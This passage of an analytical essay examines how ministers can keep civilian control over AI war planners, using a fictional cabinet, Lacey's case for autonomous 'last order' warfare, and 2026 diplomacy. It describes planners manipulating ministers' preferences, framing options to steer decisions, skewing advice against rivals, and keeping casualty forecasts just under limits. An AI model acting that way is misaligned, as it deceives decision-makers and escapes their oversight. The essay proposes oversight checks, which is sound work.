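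The models in these experiments were instructed to persuade. A planner would need no such instruction if it were scored against the ministers' concerns as they changed, because it could raise its score by changing them. The systems in the War College test had the opposite fault and conceded as soon as an examiner objected. But a planner could concede every detail and still steer the decision by choosing which options to show.

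### Rival planners and other checks

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how people can keep formal authority over a decision while an AI system ranks, frames and narrows what they see. Ministers therefore need some source of information that the planner has not arranged for them.

A rival planner is the obvious candidate. If Velden buys a second system and the two disagree about the ally, ministers know where to ask questions. How much a rival helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes. Suppose each planner misses a particular danger with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Then

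*P(both miss it) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)*

If each planner has a 20 percent chance of missing the danger and their errors are unrelated, both miss it 4 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss it 12 percent of the time. If both products run on the same underlying model with similar instructions, the figure could approach 20 percent, and the second planner adds little except confidence. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this wider problem "algorithmic monoculture", in which common designs reduce the variety of thinking that might reveal a surprise. Buying from two companies doesn't guarantee independence. In Chupilkin's test of models from several developers, most gave the greatest weight to the chance of success.

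Rival advisers may also distort their advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses a forecasting game in which people play city managers and can get advice from two AI sources. In one part, the main adviser follows a fixed policy of counteracting the other. An AI planner that expects ministers to compromise between its advice and a rival's could likewise skew its advice to offset the rival's, much as a military staff may pad a troop request that it expects the White House to cut.

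Independent civilian staff can look for what both planners left out, as Cheney's staff did when they found an alternative to the generals' first plan for the Gulf War. But such a staff needs access to the planner's data, people who understand war, and a leader who listens. Westmoreland, for example, kept his command after civilian analysts had found the flaw in his strategy. A modern staff could also fail by having the same planner do most of its work, because its report would then only look independent.

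The minister could more easily ask for several framings. The planner could present the offensive once by its casualties and once by the villages it frees, then make the best case for taking only the dam. If her preference changes with the wording, she learns that it isn't settled. But a planner that writes every version also decides which facts appear in all of them. She would also have to run each version several times, because current models' answers vary by chance.

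Stated assumptions give ministers a way to challenge a planner without having to out-argue it. Suppose the full offensive is worth 100 to the cabinet if Karst's ally stays out and −100 if it enters, while taking the dam is worth 60 either way. If q is the chance that the ally enters, the offensive is better only when

*100 × (1 − q) − 100 × q > 60, which means q < 20 percent*

The planner can show ministers that threshold along with its recommendation. They then need only ask diplomats and intelligence officers whether the chance is really below one in five. Churchill's questions about the VICTOR exercise worked similarly.

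This works best for assumptions that someone can check before the war. Trump's belief that Iran would capitulate before it closed the strait was clear, but nobody could have tested it without fighting. A planner may also bury the important assumption in a list of 400, so it should rank them by how easily a plausible change in each would reverse its advice. But the ranking covers only assumptions the planner has identified. The Air Force's weather errors were hard to catch because the plans looked sound.

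These checks give a minister reasons she can state in public for overruling a planner with a famous record, though doing so is still risky. If she can say that the planner assumed a 10 percent chance of a wider war and her diplomats put it at 40 percent, she is no longer just setting her opinion against a machine's. If she accepts all its forecasts and still thinks the villages aren't worth the deaths, she doesn't need a better forecast, because the planner has no expertise in what the villages are worth to Velden.

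### Lacey's last order

All of these checks take time. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, argues in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that there will be no time for them once two advanced AIs are fighting each other. He expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people, by 2035 even on a cautious reading of the forecasts. An AI that reaches that level only in war might arrive sooner. In a war between two such AIs, both sides would launch cyberattacks and thousands of drone swarms, and their systems would rewrite their own methods as they fought.

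Lacey concludes that a country will lose if it keeps people "in the loop", where they approve actions, or even "on the loop", where they watch and can intervene. Its machines would have to wait for a human answer while the enemy's machines kept shooting.

People must therefore give their instructions before the war. Armies already write down a commander's intent, a statement of purpose that guides subordinates when the plan fails. Lacey imagines one that runs to tens of thousands of pages and serves as the commander's "first and last order" once the war begins. Officers and AI systems would develop it together through thousands of simulations. It would have to include moral limits, because the machines would have none of their own.

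He still wants people to decide whether to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war, but their systems could defend them without permission if an enemy attacked first. He also wants officers to study war more deeply than ever, since nobody will have time to learn once it starts.

### Fast battles and slow decisions about aims

Lacey's premise about speed is plausible. People still took part in the American targeting of Iran, and software that didn't have to wait for them could act much faster. It is less clear that speed decides wars. Lacey cites the pace of those strikes as evidence of what AI can do, but the strikes left Iran's government in place and the strait mostly closed.

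He also concedes that the loser of the first machine battle may refuse to accept defeat, or that both sides may run out of drones and missiles before either wins. AI systems may also fail in situations outside their training data. Soldiers would then have to fight on the ground, and leaders would have days or weeks to reconsider. In any of these cases, the commander's intent should not be the last order.

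Even a very long statement of intent would be an incomplete contract, and Lacey unintentionally gives an example of what it might miss. If losses in the Taiwan Strait became too heavy, he writes, AI agents might shift forces there or "even abandon operations in the Strait in search of better opportunities elsewhere." He presents this as a way to allocate forces, but in a war to defend Taiwan it could mean giving up the war aim.

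Decisions about aims usually take much longer than decisions about targets. Lincoln took years to make the end of slavery a condition of peace, and the Trump administration's terms for ending the war with Iran changed over days, weeks and months. Velden's planner may choose a thousand targets in an hour, but the cabinet will rarely change how much it values the villages in that time.

A few fast actions do have lasting political effects. Khamenei's death in the opening strikes of the Iran war gave the surviving leaders a reason to endure almost anything. If Velden's drones sink a ship belonging to Karst's ally, the cabinet may face a wider war before the prime minister hears about the sinking. Speed is most dangerous to civilian control when an engagement includes an irreversible action of this kind.

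Velden can weigh a pause in the same units as its other choices. Let q be the chance that ministers would change course if they reviewed the aim now, B what they would gain by doing so, and L what the army would lose by waiting for them. A pause is worthwhile if

*q × B > L*

Suppose B is 160, the difference between a disastrous offensive and taking only the dam. In the first hour of fighting, q is 1 percent and L is 30, so stopping would be foolish. On the fifth day the front is quiet, q has risen to 25 percent and L has fallen to 5, so a review is clearly worthwhile. But if the ally starts to mobilise in that first hour, q might jump to 30 percent, and the expected gain of 48 would justify a pause even during the fighting.

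Lacey would answer that L is far above 30 when a pause could destroy the whole force. In that case, ministers can't wait until the battle to decide about the ally's ships. They have to decide beforehand whether to forbid the attack or accept the risk.

### What governments said in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their understanding in two ways in one interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". He later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." The first version would rule out Lacey's war, but the second might allow it,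 because a person would still give the order to start. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

Other governments were negotiating about autonomous weapons, and Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported progress in September. In November, the 128 parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding ban on weapons that can kill without a person giving the final order to fire. The United States and others opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a ban, so the conference agreed only to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the weapons. The Swiss foreign ministry called this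 a significant step forward, while campaigners called it the lowest common denominator.

These positions concern who gives the final order to fire a weapon or launch an operation. A cabinet using a fixed-objective planner could satisfy all of them and still approve an offensive whose assumptions nobody had questioned. An earlier American-led declaration on military AI, endorsed by nearly 60 countries as of October 2024, comes closer to addressing the problem of deference. Kahn and colleagues report that it asks states to train the people who use or approve such systems not to rely on them too much.

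### Dialogue before the war, bounded orders during it

Velden has an option between constant questioning and a last order. Its ministers could question the planner at length before the fighting, then let it act alone within limits, and reopen the aim at set points.

For the first stage, the planner must offer courses of action with different end states, show which assumptions its advice depends on, and ask about irreversible actions. Lacey's simulations would be useful here if ministers took part as well as officers, because a minister might learn in an afternoon that she would rather lose the villages than fight the ally.

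The ministers must take time to answer uncomfortable hypothetical questions, which politicians often avoid because the answers may leak. Their answers may also be poor guides to what they will want later, since a forecast of 2,500 casualties is easier to accept than the names of the first 500. The planner should therefore treat their prewar answers as evidence of what they will want, and expect some of those answers to change.

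Armies already have a method for the second stage. According to War on the Rocks, the US Army's approach, mission command, gives subordinates the commander's intent and lets them use disciplined initiative to carry it out. Lincoln gave Grant that kind of freedom in 1864 while keeping control of the peace terms. But mission command depends on mutual trust and shared understanding. Another essay in War on the Rocks argues that an AI agent, unlike a person, does not become answerable for an order it receives, so human commanders must take responsibility for every authority they give it and every risk. The essay recommends that commanders build trust by watching how agents perform when cut off from command.

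Suppose the cabinet has chosen to take the dam and the sixteen southern villages, at a forecast of 2,500 casualties. Its order might include these limits:

| Subject | What the planner may do alone | What goes back to the ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Direct troops anywhere south of the fortified pass | Any attack on the pass or the four villages below it |
| Losses | Continue while it forecasts no more than 3,000 casualties | A higher forecast |
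| Karst's ally | Track its forces | Signs of mobilisation, or any strike that might hit its troops |
| Time | Fight for ten days | The tenth day, whatever the result |

To respect these limits, the planner has to predict when it will reach one, because troops can't just stop under the guns on the ridge. It needs a defensible position ready for each limit. It also needs a rule for when ministers don't answer, and the safest is usually to hold that position. Someone other than the planner should count the casualties, because if the planner's score depends on continuing the offensive, it has an incentive to keep its casualty forecast just below the limit.

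The ministers have to set limits tight enough to matter and accept that some of these limits will lose them opportunities. For example, the army may find the pass undefended on the third day but have to wait for permission to take it. An enemy can also exploit limits. If Karst learns that 3,000 casualties will halt the offensive, it may try to inflict them quickly, so ministers should keep the numbers secret and, when a limit is reached, meet to decide whether to continue instead of stopping automatically.

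### When ministers reopen the aim

Fixed review dates guard against a war that drifts without any single alarming event. Unexpected events, such as the ally's mobilisation or a peace offer from Karst, should also trigger a review, and so should any new aim. Reopening the strait became an American condition only after Iran had closed it. A review at that point would have required the administration to estimate what reopening the strait would take before adding the condition.

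At each review, the planner should show the aim as ministers first stated it, which of its forecasts have failed, and what smaller or larger aims are still possible. It must also be able to recommend leaving the remaining villages to Karst. In Payne's simulated crises the models never made a concession, so builders would have to test whether their planner can propose one.

The leader has the harder task. A prime minister who has promised on television to free every village will find it painful to ask whether those villages are still worth fighting for, and she may treat the meeting as a formality. Officers may see the meeting as a sign of weakness. She can make this easier by announcing at the start that the cabinet will review its aims regularly, without giving dates, so that a meeting doesn't look like a retreat.

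The order must also specify what the planner does while ministers deliberate. If the planner keeps the army advancing under its old instructions, troops may reach the pass before the cabinet has decided whether it wants the villages. If everything stops, Karst gets time to bring up more guns. A sensible compromise is to let the planner defend the ground it holds and keep its supply routes open, but take no new ground and strike nothing beyond the ridge until the ministers have finished.
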